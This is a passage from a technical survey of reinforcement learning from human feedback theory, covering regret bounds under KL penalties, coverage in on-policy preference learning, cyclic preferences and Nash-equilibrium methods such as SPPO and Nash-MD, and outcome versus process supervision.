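The greedy bound does not contain the eluder dimension d_E, so it is smaller than the optimistic bound when the KL penalty is strong. Ignoring constants, this requires e^(2η)·log T < d_E. With 4,096 linear features, d_E is about 4,096·log T, so η must be below about 4.2, or β above about 0.24. With a weaker penalty, the optimistic bound is smaller.

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with an optimistic algorithm called KL-UCB in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran both for 5,000 rounds at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000, with ten random seeds each. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but KL-UCB eventually overtook it as η increased.

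Wang and colleagues consider these results a close match with their theory. The results show the predicted direction of the trade-off, but they can't confirm the size of the bounds. At η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof allow total regret of about 29,000 over 5,000 rounds. Step 1 alone limits it to 2,500, since no squared error exceeds 1. At larger η, the full bound exceeds this limit by a greater factor. The experiment therefore shows that greedy sampling can work well where the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

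### What the constants amount to

The bounds behave very differently at the penalties that language-model training might use. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01 or 0.02. The last column of the table shows, ignoring logarithms, how many rounds must pass before logarithmic regret becomes possible in a bandit with 1,000 separate actions.

| β | η | e^(2η) | η²K for K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
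| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 × 10⁸ | 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2.5 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10 million |

At β = 0.02, the greedy bound guarantees a small average loss only when T is well above 10⁴³, far more than the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. Applying the theorem to an actual training run also requires knowing the range of the reward model's scores, because the exponent is twice that range divided by β. In the toy example, where rewards range from 0 to 2, the factor at β = 0.1 is e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

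Part of this exponential dependence is real, as Xie and colleagues' two-response example showed for online DPO. Drawing one response from the reference policy would not solve the problem quickly in that example, because the reference policy also gives the better response extremely rarely. But at β = 0.01 the example guarantees failure for only about 134,000 rounds, not 10⁸⁷, so it does not rule out a much better bound for greedy sampling, especially when the reference policy gives good responses reasonably often.

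The last column is a limit for every algorithm, including optimistic ones. It comes from Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, who studied bandits with K separate actions. They prove that the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

- √(K·T·log T) when T is below η²K, and
- η·K·log²T when T is above it,

up to logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ. They also prove lower bounds of nearly the same size. On the hardest problems, no algorithm can do better than about √(KT) in the first case or η·K·log(T/(η²K)) in the second.

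The upper bound in the second case comes from summing the squared errors of the reward estimates. After n trials of an action, the squared error of its estimated reward is of order 1/n. Summing over all the trials of one action gives about log T, so K actions contribute about K·log T. Making the bound hold with high probability adds another factor of log T.

The change occurs at η²K because the quadratic approximation works only when errors are small compared with β. A squared error divided by 2β is smaller than the error itself only if the error is below 2β. With K actions and T rounds, typical errors are about √(K/T), so the benefit begins when √(K/T) falls to about β, at T ≈ K/β² = η²K. For η = 100 and K = 1,000, this is 10 million rounds. With the log T factor included, √(KT) does not exceed ηK·log T until about 5 billion rounds.

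The faster rate also helps only at high accuracy. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that coming within ε of the best regularized value requires a number of samples at least of order log N times the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε². Because η = 1/β, η/ε is smaller only if ε is below β. At β = 0.01, the faster rate does not help a developer who only needs to come within 0.02.

Ji and colleagues saw the change in a simulation of KL-UCB with four actions. They ran it for a million rounds at η = 5, 20, 100, 500 and infinity, varying the gap between rewards to approximate the worst case. Without a penalty (η = infinity), regret grew like √T. With a penalty, growth gradually slowed, and it slowed more at smaller η. The theory predicts that logarithmic growth can begin after about η²K rounds, which is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and 1 million for the four finite values of η. The run at η = 500 therefore ended just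 as logarithmic growth could begin.

### When only the top-ranked response counts

A learner may identify the best response long before it has learned the right probability for every response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies this easier goal using *temperature-zero regret*. In each round, this regret is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The responses sampled during training do not count toward it.

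Kang proves that when greedy online training draws both responses from the current policy, the expected total of this regret stays below a constant, however long training continues. With a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

The toy example shows why the rate can be so fast. y3 has a 73% chance of beating y2 in each comparison, and the fit ranks them wrongly only if y3 loses more of the sampled comparisons than it wins. The probability of that falls by roughly a factor of ten for every 19 additional comparisons. Because it falls exponentially, the expected total of such errors is finite even over infinitely many rounds. The error in the estimated size of the gap shrinks only like 1/√n, and the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective only like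 1/n.

This argument depends on a gap between the best and second-best responses. Kang assumes the gap is at least a fixed positive amount on essentially every prompt, under both the true reward function and every candidate. He justifies this by noting that people may not reliably notice very small differences. But many prompts have several almost equally good answers, and the assumption excludes these prompts.

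Requiring the gap for every candidate is even more restrictive. Suppose one candidate gives the toy responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 2 and 1. Any continuous path between these reward functions must pass through one where responses tie for first place, which violates the assumption. A continuous family of candidates, such as all linear rewards or neural networks with bounded weights, can therefore satisfy the assumption only if the candidates already agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is best. The theorem is informative for a finite list of clearly different reward functions, but not for a typical neural reward model.

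The constant in the online regret bound also grows exponentially with η. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. At B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 for η = 1 and about 10³⁴⁷ for η = 100.

Kang's simulation gave more encouraging results than these constants. It had six actions, five-dimensional contexts and linear rewards, with η set to 1, 2 or 3. In all three cases, average regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. In the test with fixed data, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a curve proportional to 1/n. Kang had searched for a problem with a gap of at least 0.2 on every context, and the one he selected had a minimum gap of 0.27. But the fitted class did not satisfy his assumption, because it included a reward function that gives all six actions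 the same reward. This suggests that a gap in the true reward may be enough in simple problems, even if the current proof requires more.

Finding the top-ranked response from a language model would require searching every possible text, and best-of-N sampling only approximates that search. Most users receive responses sampled directly from the policy, so temperature-zero regret does not measure their quality.

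### Better coverage with each batch

Another explanation is that as the policy improves, it gives good responses more often, so the next batch contains more comparisons that help to estimate those responses' rewards. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes this process for DPO with no exploration bonus. Each round trains a new policy on a fresh batch of labeled response pairs sampled from the current policy.

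For example, suppose there are two responses with rewards 0 and 1, the reference policy gives the better one once in 1,000 tries, and β = 0.2. The optimal regularized policy gives the better one about 13% of the time. Only pairs that contain both responses are useful, and a batch of 10,000 pairs from the reference policy has about 20 of them, so the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 0.5.

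Suppose the first estimate is one standard error too low, putting the gap at 0.5. The new policy still gives the better response about 1.2% of the time, so its batch of 10,000 contains about 240 useful comparisons. If the next estimate is also one standard error too low, the third batch contains about 1,250, and the standard error falls to 0.06. With 30,000 comparisons from the reference policy alone, the standard error would be 0.29. Matching the third batch would take about 620,000 comparisons from the reference policy.

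The first batch has to be large enough for this to begin. A batch of 100 pairs has only an 18% chance of containing the better response. If that response appears once and loses its comparison by chance, the updated policy may produce it less often, which makes the next batch less informative. The theorem therefore requires each batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on coverage. Above this threshold, each update moves the policy into a smaller region around the target where coverage is better, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

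For loglinear policies, the threshold depends on how poorly the target could be covered by a policy whose parameters are within distance R of the target's. The simplest bound on this coverage is e^(2R), and R must be at least the length of the reward's weight vector divided by β. If that vector has length 1 and β is 0.01, the smallest allowed R gives a bound of e^200, the same factor as in the greedy regret bound. The true coverage may be much better, and in some problems it may worsen only polynomially with R. But the theorem does not show that the batches used in practice are large enough.

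The paper also proves a lower bound for methods that learn from comparisons drawn only from the reference policy. On some problems with d possible responses, any such method has a KL error of at least order C/n after n comparisons, where C is the coverage factor and n is large enough that C/n is below 1/d². The method therefore needs about C times as many comparisons as it would with ideal coverage, and collecting more data does not reduce this factor.

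The paper gives a total of order C·log(1/ε) comparisons for on-policy DPO to reach parameter error ε, against an offline lower bound of C/ε². The logarithmic total can't hold for arbitrarily small ε when judges vote randomly. Even with perfect coverage, estimating a reward gap from n votes leaves a standard error of at least 2/√n, so the total must eventually grow like 1/ε². The comparison makes more sense as a description of how many extra comparisons poor coverage requires. On-policy training needs most of those extra comparisons in its early rounds, whereas offline training has the same poor coverage throughout.

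If a labeler returns exact reward differences instead of votes, the feedback has no noise. The paper proves faster rates for on-policy methods that learn from these differences. It also proposes selecting pairs by an *optimal design*, which chooses comparisons that cover all directions in the feature space. This design removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage and guarantees convergence in two rounds, but the learner has to choose responses by their features instead of sampling both from its current policy.

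### The gap between online and offline training

The paper cites eight studies from 2024 in which on-policy preference learning did better than offline training. In its own experiments on language models, on-policy DPO also beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

In Swamy and colleagues' comparison, online DPO outperformed offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points, but its new labels came from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons. People never judged the new responses, so better coverage in the human data can't explain the improvement. The new responses could still have improved coverage in a way that helped the policy learn the reward model's preferences, but this would not have corrected the reward model's errors.

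Some of the benefit of sampling from the current policy may not require labels on the new responses, since Song and colleagues' HyPO beat DPO by using unlabeled samples to control the policy's divergence. An experiment that compares "online" with "offline" training can therefore combine the effects of new judgments, a reward model's generalization, and direct control of divergence. Separating these effects would require training runs that use the same number of human judgments and differ only in which responses people judge.

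## Preferences that no single reward explains

Most of the guarantees so far assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a single reward and therefore ranks all the responses. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The model turns a 60% win rate into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the three gaps around the cycle would add to 1.22. But for any reward function, the gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add to zero, so no reward function can reproduce these win rates. If people judge all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data there is.

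### What a fitted reward represents

A population's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three groups of equal size. One group ranks three responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the preferred response in each pair wins 67% of the time. If 40% of the judges have no opinion and vote at random, the win rates fall to 60%.

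Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the judge is. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. Borda count is named after a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favorite's closest rival last.

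The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2 units, but users prefer the response that includes it in only 20% of comparisons, so the fitted reward for including it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

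Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always rank responses by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. The ranking fitted to comparisons does agree with average value if differences between judges act like the same random noise on every response.

They also measured the effect of mixing two criteria in a public Anthropic dataset, where annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

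The fitted reward also depends on which responses people compare. Munos and colleagues prove that if both responses come from a policy π, the fit reproduces each response's average win rate against π, but not necessarily the win rate for each pair. If π gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their average win rates against π in the cycle are 52%, 45% and 53%, so the fit ranks C first. Once training makes C the most common response, the next fit ranks B first, and the one after that ranks A first. Collecting new comparisons after each round can therefore make training favor C, B and A in turn indefinitely.

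### Preference as a game between two policies

A *preference model* avoids this problem by taking both responses as input and predicting the probability P(y ≻ y′) that y wins. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions do not depend on how often each pair appeared. But a table of win rates does not by itself define a best policy. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

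max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and co-authors were the first to study this goal for RLHF. It describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. This policy is the von Neumann winner from the theory of dueling bandits. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*.

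In the cycle, a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has a win rate of

- 0.5 + 0.1(c − b) against always answering A,
- 0.5 + 0.1(a − c) against always answering B, and
- 0.5 + 0.1(b − a) against always answering C.

These all stay at or above 0.5 only if a, b and c each equal 1/3. Always answering A would lose 60% of the time to an opponent that always answers C. Mixing may be unnecessary when there is no cycle. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that response.

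The regularized version of the game charges each player for leaving the reference policy:

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

It has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*, and this policy satisfies

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π*|x)/β ) / Z(x).

This is the formula for the Gibbs policy, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against π*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that game theorists call this a *quantal response equilibrium*. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula has to be solved for π*. If the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.643, 0.193 and 0.164 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 they are 0.377, 0.277 and 0.346, which is much closer to equal.

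Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, maximizing the win rate and maximizing average reward can favor different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one otherwise has an average reward of 0.73. Always giving the middle response earns only 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of comparisons against that policy. Such differences can arise when a penalty or a limited network keeps the policy from always choosing the best response.

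### Self-play algorithms

One way to find π* is to compute each response's win rate against the current policy, put these win rates into the formula, and repeat. In the cycle with a uniform reference policy, each repetition multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 0.058/β. The method therefore converges at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 each repetition makes the deviation almost six times as large. Practical algorithms take smaller steps to avoid this growth.

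Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classic algorithm called multiplicative weights. With learning rate α, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( α·P(y ≻ π_t) ).

Their method, SPPO, samples several responses per prompt from π_t, estimates their win rates P̂ against π_t with a preference model, and trains the new policy to minimize the average of

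( log( π_θ(y)/π_t(y) ) − α( P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) )².

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of two responses' probabilities, whereas this loss gives each response its own target. A response that wins 80% of the time should gain 0.3α in log-probability, so this loss directly discourages likelihood displacement. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the margin P̂ − ½ is uncalibrated and adjusts it for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

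The guarantee for multiplicative weights applies to the average of the policies, not to the last one. With K possible responses, a uniform starting policy and a suitable α, no opponent can beat the average of T policies with probability above ½ + √(log K/(2T)). Even for the 10⁹⁴ twenty-token sentences, 43,000 exact updates lower this bound to 55%. But using the average policy would require storing every network and picking one at random for each prompt.

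The last policy may be no good at all. In the cycle, each exact update changes KL(π* ‖ π_t) by

log E[ exp( α·P(y ≻ π_t) ) ] − α/2, with y drawn from π_t.

A policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the average of P(y ≻ π_t) is ½. By Jensen's inequality, this change is therefore never negative. Unless training starts at the equilibrium, every update moves the policy further away from it.

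Munos and colleagues fix this with *Nash-MD*, which pulls both the policy and its opponent back towards the reference policy. It first forms the mixture

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−αβ) · π_ref(y)^(αβ)

and then updates the policy by playing against that mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( α·P(y ≻ m_t) ).

Each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − αβ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2α².

The pull shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed fraction, and the 2α² term is the most that the step itself can add. Reducing α over time as 2/(β(t+2)) gives

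KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1)).

This is *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after 80,000 updates at β = 0.1, or after 8 million at β = 0.01.

Shani and co-authors later proved last-iterate convergence for MTPO, a method for conversations with several turns. Its single-turn update also starts from m_t, but the opponent is the current policy:

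π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( α·P(y ≻ π_t) ).

According to Munos and colleagues, the guaranteed convergence speed depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability under the reference policy. That probability is tiny for a language model, and the Nash-MD bound does not depend on it.

These theorems assume that the learner knows the exact win rate of every response, so their bounds are on the number of updates rather than the number of human judgments. To train a language model, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient that gives response y the reward P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where the opponent's response y′ comes from a mixture like m_t. Computing that mixture over full responses is infeasible, so they mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time.

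### Regret without a reward function

When the win rates are unknown, the learner has to estimate them from judgments. Regret is then the sum over rounds t of ½ − min_π′ J(π_t, π′). Each term measures how far the win rate of policy π_t falls below ½ against its strongest opponent π′.

Wu, Yang and colleagues proved the first log T bound for general preferences. Their greedy algorithm works as it does under Bradley–Terry, except that it fits a preference model and samples from that model's regularized equilibrium. It needs no exploration bonus because, as before, the KL penalty keeps every candidate equilibrium within a factor of e^η of the reference policy. Wang and colleagues sharpened the analysis to a regret of order

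η · e^(3η) · log T · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate preference models. The exponent was 2η under Bradley–Terry. At β = 0.1, the factor e^(3η) is about 10¹³. Wang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with an exploration bonus avoids the exponential factor, but its bound contains the eluder dimension.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also show that about 1/ε comparisons from a fixed dataset are enough if the data cover the equilibrium policy. Huang and colleagues prove that such coverage is not enough for general preferences, but their theorem concerns win rates without a KL penalty. With the penalty, data that cover one candidate equilibrium also cover all the others, up to a factor of e^(2η).

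Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the preferences. Each response has a vector of d features φ(y), and

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) ),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so that the win rates of y and y′ add up to one. The model can represent cycles. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and let Θ have the entries 0, 0.47, −0.47 and 0. The term inside σ is then 0.47 times the sine of the angle from one response to the other, which gives all three 60% win rates exactly.

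Lee and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's exploitable gap is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ. Their proof uses only the strong convexity of the penalty, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The result therefore also covers penalties such as entropy and the χ²-divergence, while earlier proofs relied on the exact formula for the KL solution. Greedy sampling has regret of at most order

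min( η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, d²·√(T/C_min) ),

up to logarithms in the second term and a factor for the slope of σ. C_min measures how well an exploration policy, which supplies the second response in each pair, covers all directions in the feature space.

C_min is at most 1/d, so the first bound is at least of order η·d⁵·(log T)². For d = 4,096, d⁵ is about 10¹⁸. The theorem thus avoids an impractical dependence on η, but its dependence on d is also impractical. If Θ has low rank 2r, exploring first and then committing to one policy gives regret of order √(ηrT)/C_min², which can be smaller than the first bound when T is not large compared with powers of d.

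### Evidence that cycles matter

The game is most useful if real preferences contain cycles, and the evidence for this is thin. Wu, Sun and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments on inconsistent human choices, while Munos and colleagues describe human intransitivity as a long-studied question. Munos and colleagues also found that a preference model can predict judgments more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward model. But a model that takes both responses as input could have that advantage even if preferences were transitive.

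Results from Munos and colleagues offer a more direct test. They trained policies to summarize text and had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare 14 of them in pairs. The results contain a cycle, in which the RLHF policy beat a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat an average of past policies 51.2% of the time, and that average beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time. These margins could easily be noise, since it takes about 10,000 independent comparisons to put a 51% win rate two standard errors above 50%.

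One version of Nash-MD, whose opponent was close to the current policy, beat all 13 other policies. The equilibrium among the 14 is therefore to always use that version, and the cycle does not affect it. This version beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, but plain self-play lost narrowly to RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because RLHF used a reward model, the others used a preference model, and nobody tuned the methods carefully.

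Wu, Sun and colleagues used SPPO to train two chat models on about 60,000 prompts. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 38.77%. Both gained more than 11 percentage points. SPPO also beat repeated rounds of DPO and IPO on several other benchmarks.

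These gains show that SPPO works, but they don't establish that handling cyclic preferences is the reason. Repeated IPO on self-generated responses is also designed to find the equilibrium of a preference game, so SPPO's lead over it must come from something else, such as the loss or the tuning. A better test would measure how often the judge's preferences form cycles, then compare reward-based and game-based training on prompts where cycles occur and prompts where they don't.

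### Majorities and minorities

An equilibrium can still override a minority. If 80% of people prefer answers without grant information, the unregularized equilibrium never mentions grants, and the same would be true with a majority of 51%. A KL penalty keeps some probability on the minority's answer. With two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium produces the minority's answer about 5% of the time, while the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward produces it about once in a million responses. But the minority's share depends on β and the reference policy as well as on the size of the group, and it does not depend on how much its members care.

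Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximization does. In their example, three groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. Each group has a strict preference about only one pair of responses, and together these preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Maximizing a fitted reward selects a single response, and a small shift in group sizes changes which one.

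This reply works only when preferences form a cycle, and it compares the equilibrium with reward maximization without a KL penalty. With a moderate penalty, a Gibbs policy would also mix the three responses, because the fitted rewards in the example are almost equal. Mixing also doesn't match people with the answers they want. In the earlier example with three rankings, everyone gets their first, second and last choice a third of the time each.

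Another defense is that the problem lies in the data, since comparisons do not record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the policy could cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

Their remedy is to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range indicates that judges disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range then penalizes answers that some judges would strongly dislike. With the combined Anthropic data, this reduced how often the model preferred the harmful answer on jailbreak prompts from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the missing context, such as a student's family income, can be added to the prompt, the policy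 can answer each group differently.

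## Long responses, conversations and the limits set by the base model

The theorems so far treat a whole response as a single action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a regret bound of order √(KT) for K separate actions is too large to be informative. Treating each token as an action reduces the choices to 100,000 per step, but the state is then the text so far, and there are 10⁴⁹⁵ possible texts of 99 tokens. A useful bound must depend on a smaller quantity, such as the logarithm of the number of responses (about 1,150), the number of features, or coverage.

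### When a response can count as one action

The model appends each token it generates to the text, so the token's effect is entirely predictable. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that this makes learning to write a response statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit problem.

The optimal policies match too. Let V(s) be the value of a partial response s, meaning the best KL-penalized reward obtainable from that point on. If the reward arrives only at the end, then

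V(s) = β log E_ref[ e^(r/β) | s ],

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing s. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β), where s′ is s with that token added. Suppose y1 in the toy example starts with the word A, while y2 and y3 start with B. At β = 1, V is 0 after A and 1.36 after B, so the optimal policy starts with B 72% of the time, up from 40%. From there it finishes with y3 48% of the time. The product is 0.34, the same probability that the Gibbs policy for whole responses gives to y3.

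In a conversation, the next state also depends on the user's reply, which is random. Tool calls also return results that the model does not choose. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a safe answer and a risky one equally often. The safe answer earns a reward of 0.6, and the risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on how the user replies. The safe answer has the higher expected reward, and the optimal policy favors it by about 2.7 to 1. Applying the Gibbs formula to whole conversations would favor the risky answer by about 27 to 1, because the formula makes conversations with a reward of 1 more likely, even though training can't change how the user replies.

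DPO has a related problem. For a sequence of states s_t and actions a_t, the total reward is

r = V(s_1) + β Σ_t log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + Σ_t ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] ),

where π* is the optimal policy. The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state was than expected. It is zero when the model writes alone. In a conversation it usually isn't, and DPO's loss leaves it out. Two conversations with the same risky answer but different user replies get the same implicit reward, although one is worth 1 and the other 0.

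The values also matter when people judge unfinished responses. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that a state-dependent term that cancels in the bandit setting does not generally cancel at the level of steps. They argue that people judge partial reasoning by how they expect it to continue. For example, two unfinished proofs may have earned no reward yet, but a judge may prefer the one that seems more likely to succeed. Kim and colleagues therefore score a step by how far its expected outcome, under the policy that continues the text, falls short of the best achievable outcome. Their loss uses DPO's log-ratio minus a correction that grows with the divergence between that policy and the optimal one. They report gains on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data.

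### Regret from comparing trajectories

A *trajectory* is the complete record of states and actions in one attempt, such as a conversation or a series of tool calls. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies a learner that runs two policies for H steps each and learns only which trajectory the judge preferred. The paper assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, with a score linear in d known features of the trajectory. The score need not be a sum over steps, so the best action can depend on everything earlier in the trajectory.

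If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute each policy's average features, and the problem resembles a linear dueling bandit with policies as the arms. As in Saha's dueling-bandit algorithm, the learner drops every policy that another clearly beats and compares the remaining pair it is most uncertain about. Its regret over T rounds is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms and factors for the range of the scores, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Writing a single response falls under this case because the transitions are known.

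When the learner has to estimate the transitions, the bound gains terms that depend on the number of states |S| and actions |A|, including one of order H·|S|·√(|A|·d·H·T). In a scripted conversation with five turns, 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, the average loss this term allows falls below 1 per round only after about 12.5 billion rounds, ignoring constants. An open conversation has far more than 1,000 states.

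Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, avoid counting states by assuming that the transition probabilities and the preferences belong to known classes of functions. They do not require a reward function, only that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. If the transitions are linear in d_P features and the preferences in d_T features, their algorithm has regret of order

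d_P·√(HT) + d_T·√T,

up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on d_P·√T + d_T·√T in the worst case, so only a factor of √H in the first term is in doubt. Comparing n trajectories per round instead of two reduces the preference term by a factor of √n for the same total number of trajectories. The drawback is computation. The algorithm searches over all policies that depend on the full history, and Chen and colleagues call it computationally inefficient.

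Wang, Liu and Jin argue in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that preference feedback mostly doesn't need a theory of its own. When preferences come from a reward through a formula such as Bradley–Terry, a learner can convert win rates back into rewards. Their interface passes these approximate rewards to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates small errors. The reduction works for MDPs with few states, linear MDPs and some broader classes, with little or no overhead. However, very large reward gaps remain hard to measure because the reduction has to recover rewards from win rates.

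### Judging the outcome or each step

A single label for a 50-step solution does not show which step went wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines *outcome supervision* as observing every step of a trajectory but only one result for the whole. Under *process supervision*, the learner also sees whether each step was valid. Labeling every k-th step falls between the two.

In an early experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per math problem and used each model to select the best of 500 new solutions. Training on step labels had a clear advantage over training on outcomes and worked better at every amount of data. A large reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels for this comparison. Outcome labels from that model also worked noticeably better than checking only the final answer, which accepts solutions that reach the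 right answer by faulty reasoning.

In theory, the advantage can be much smaller. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia et al., 2025) proves that outcome supervision has no inherent statistical disadvantage when the data have suitable coverage. A small example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and the outcome is the sum of the two step rewards. If AC earns 3, BC earns 5 and AD earns 4, then BD must earn 6, even though nobody tried BD or observed the step rewards. The calculation works because A and C each appear in two of the observed combinations.

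*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that must collect its own data. Its algorithm's guarantee depends on coverability, the coverage that ideal data would provide. Learning from comparisons is as efficient as learning from numerical outcomes. But the paper proves that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than feedback on each step.

A combination lock illustrates such a gap, though the example is not from the paper. Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two options each, and only one sequence opens it. A learner that observes only whether the lock opened may need about a million attempts to find that sequence. If each step is labeled correct or incorrect, one attempt reveals the whole combination. Jia and co-authors avoid this search problem by assuming that the learner starts with data that cover good behavior.

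The two examples also differ in the kind of outcome, since a sum gives more information than a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode of H steps into m segments and gives the learner feedback on each segment. If the feedback is the segment's total reward, using more segments barely speeds up learning. If the feedback is binary, the regret bounds depend on exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest reward for one step. With 100 steps and r_max = 0.2, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment, 148 for two and 2.7 for ten. A human comparison is also a single bit, so dividing long tasks into parts could save many judgments.

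For text, a program can compute some of the step labels. It restarts the model from a partial solution, samples several completions and uses the fraction with correct answers as the label. Kim and colleagues credit Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, with popularizing this approach. With 16 completions per step, the label's standard error is at most 0.125, and a 20-step solution requires 320 completions. Kim and colleagues note that the label depends on how the reasoning is likely to continue. A valid step can therefore get a low score if the model usually makes a mistake later.

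### Few labels but many samples

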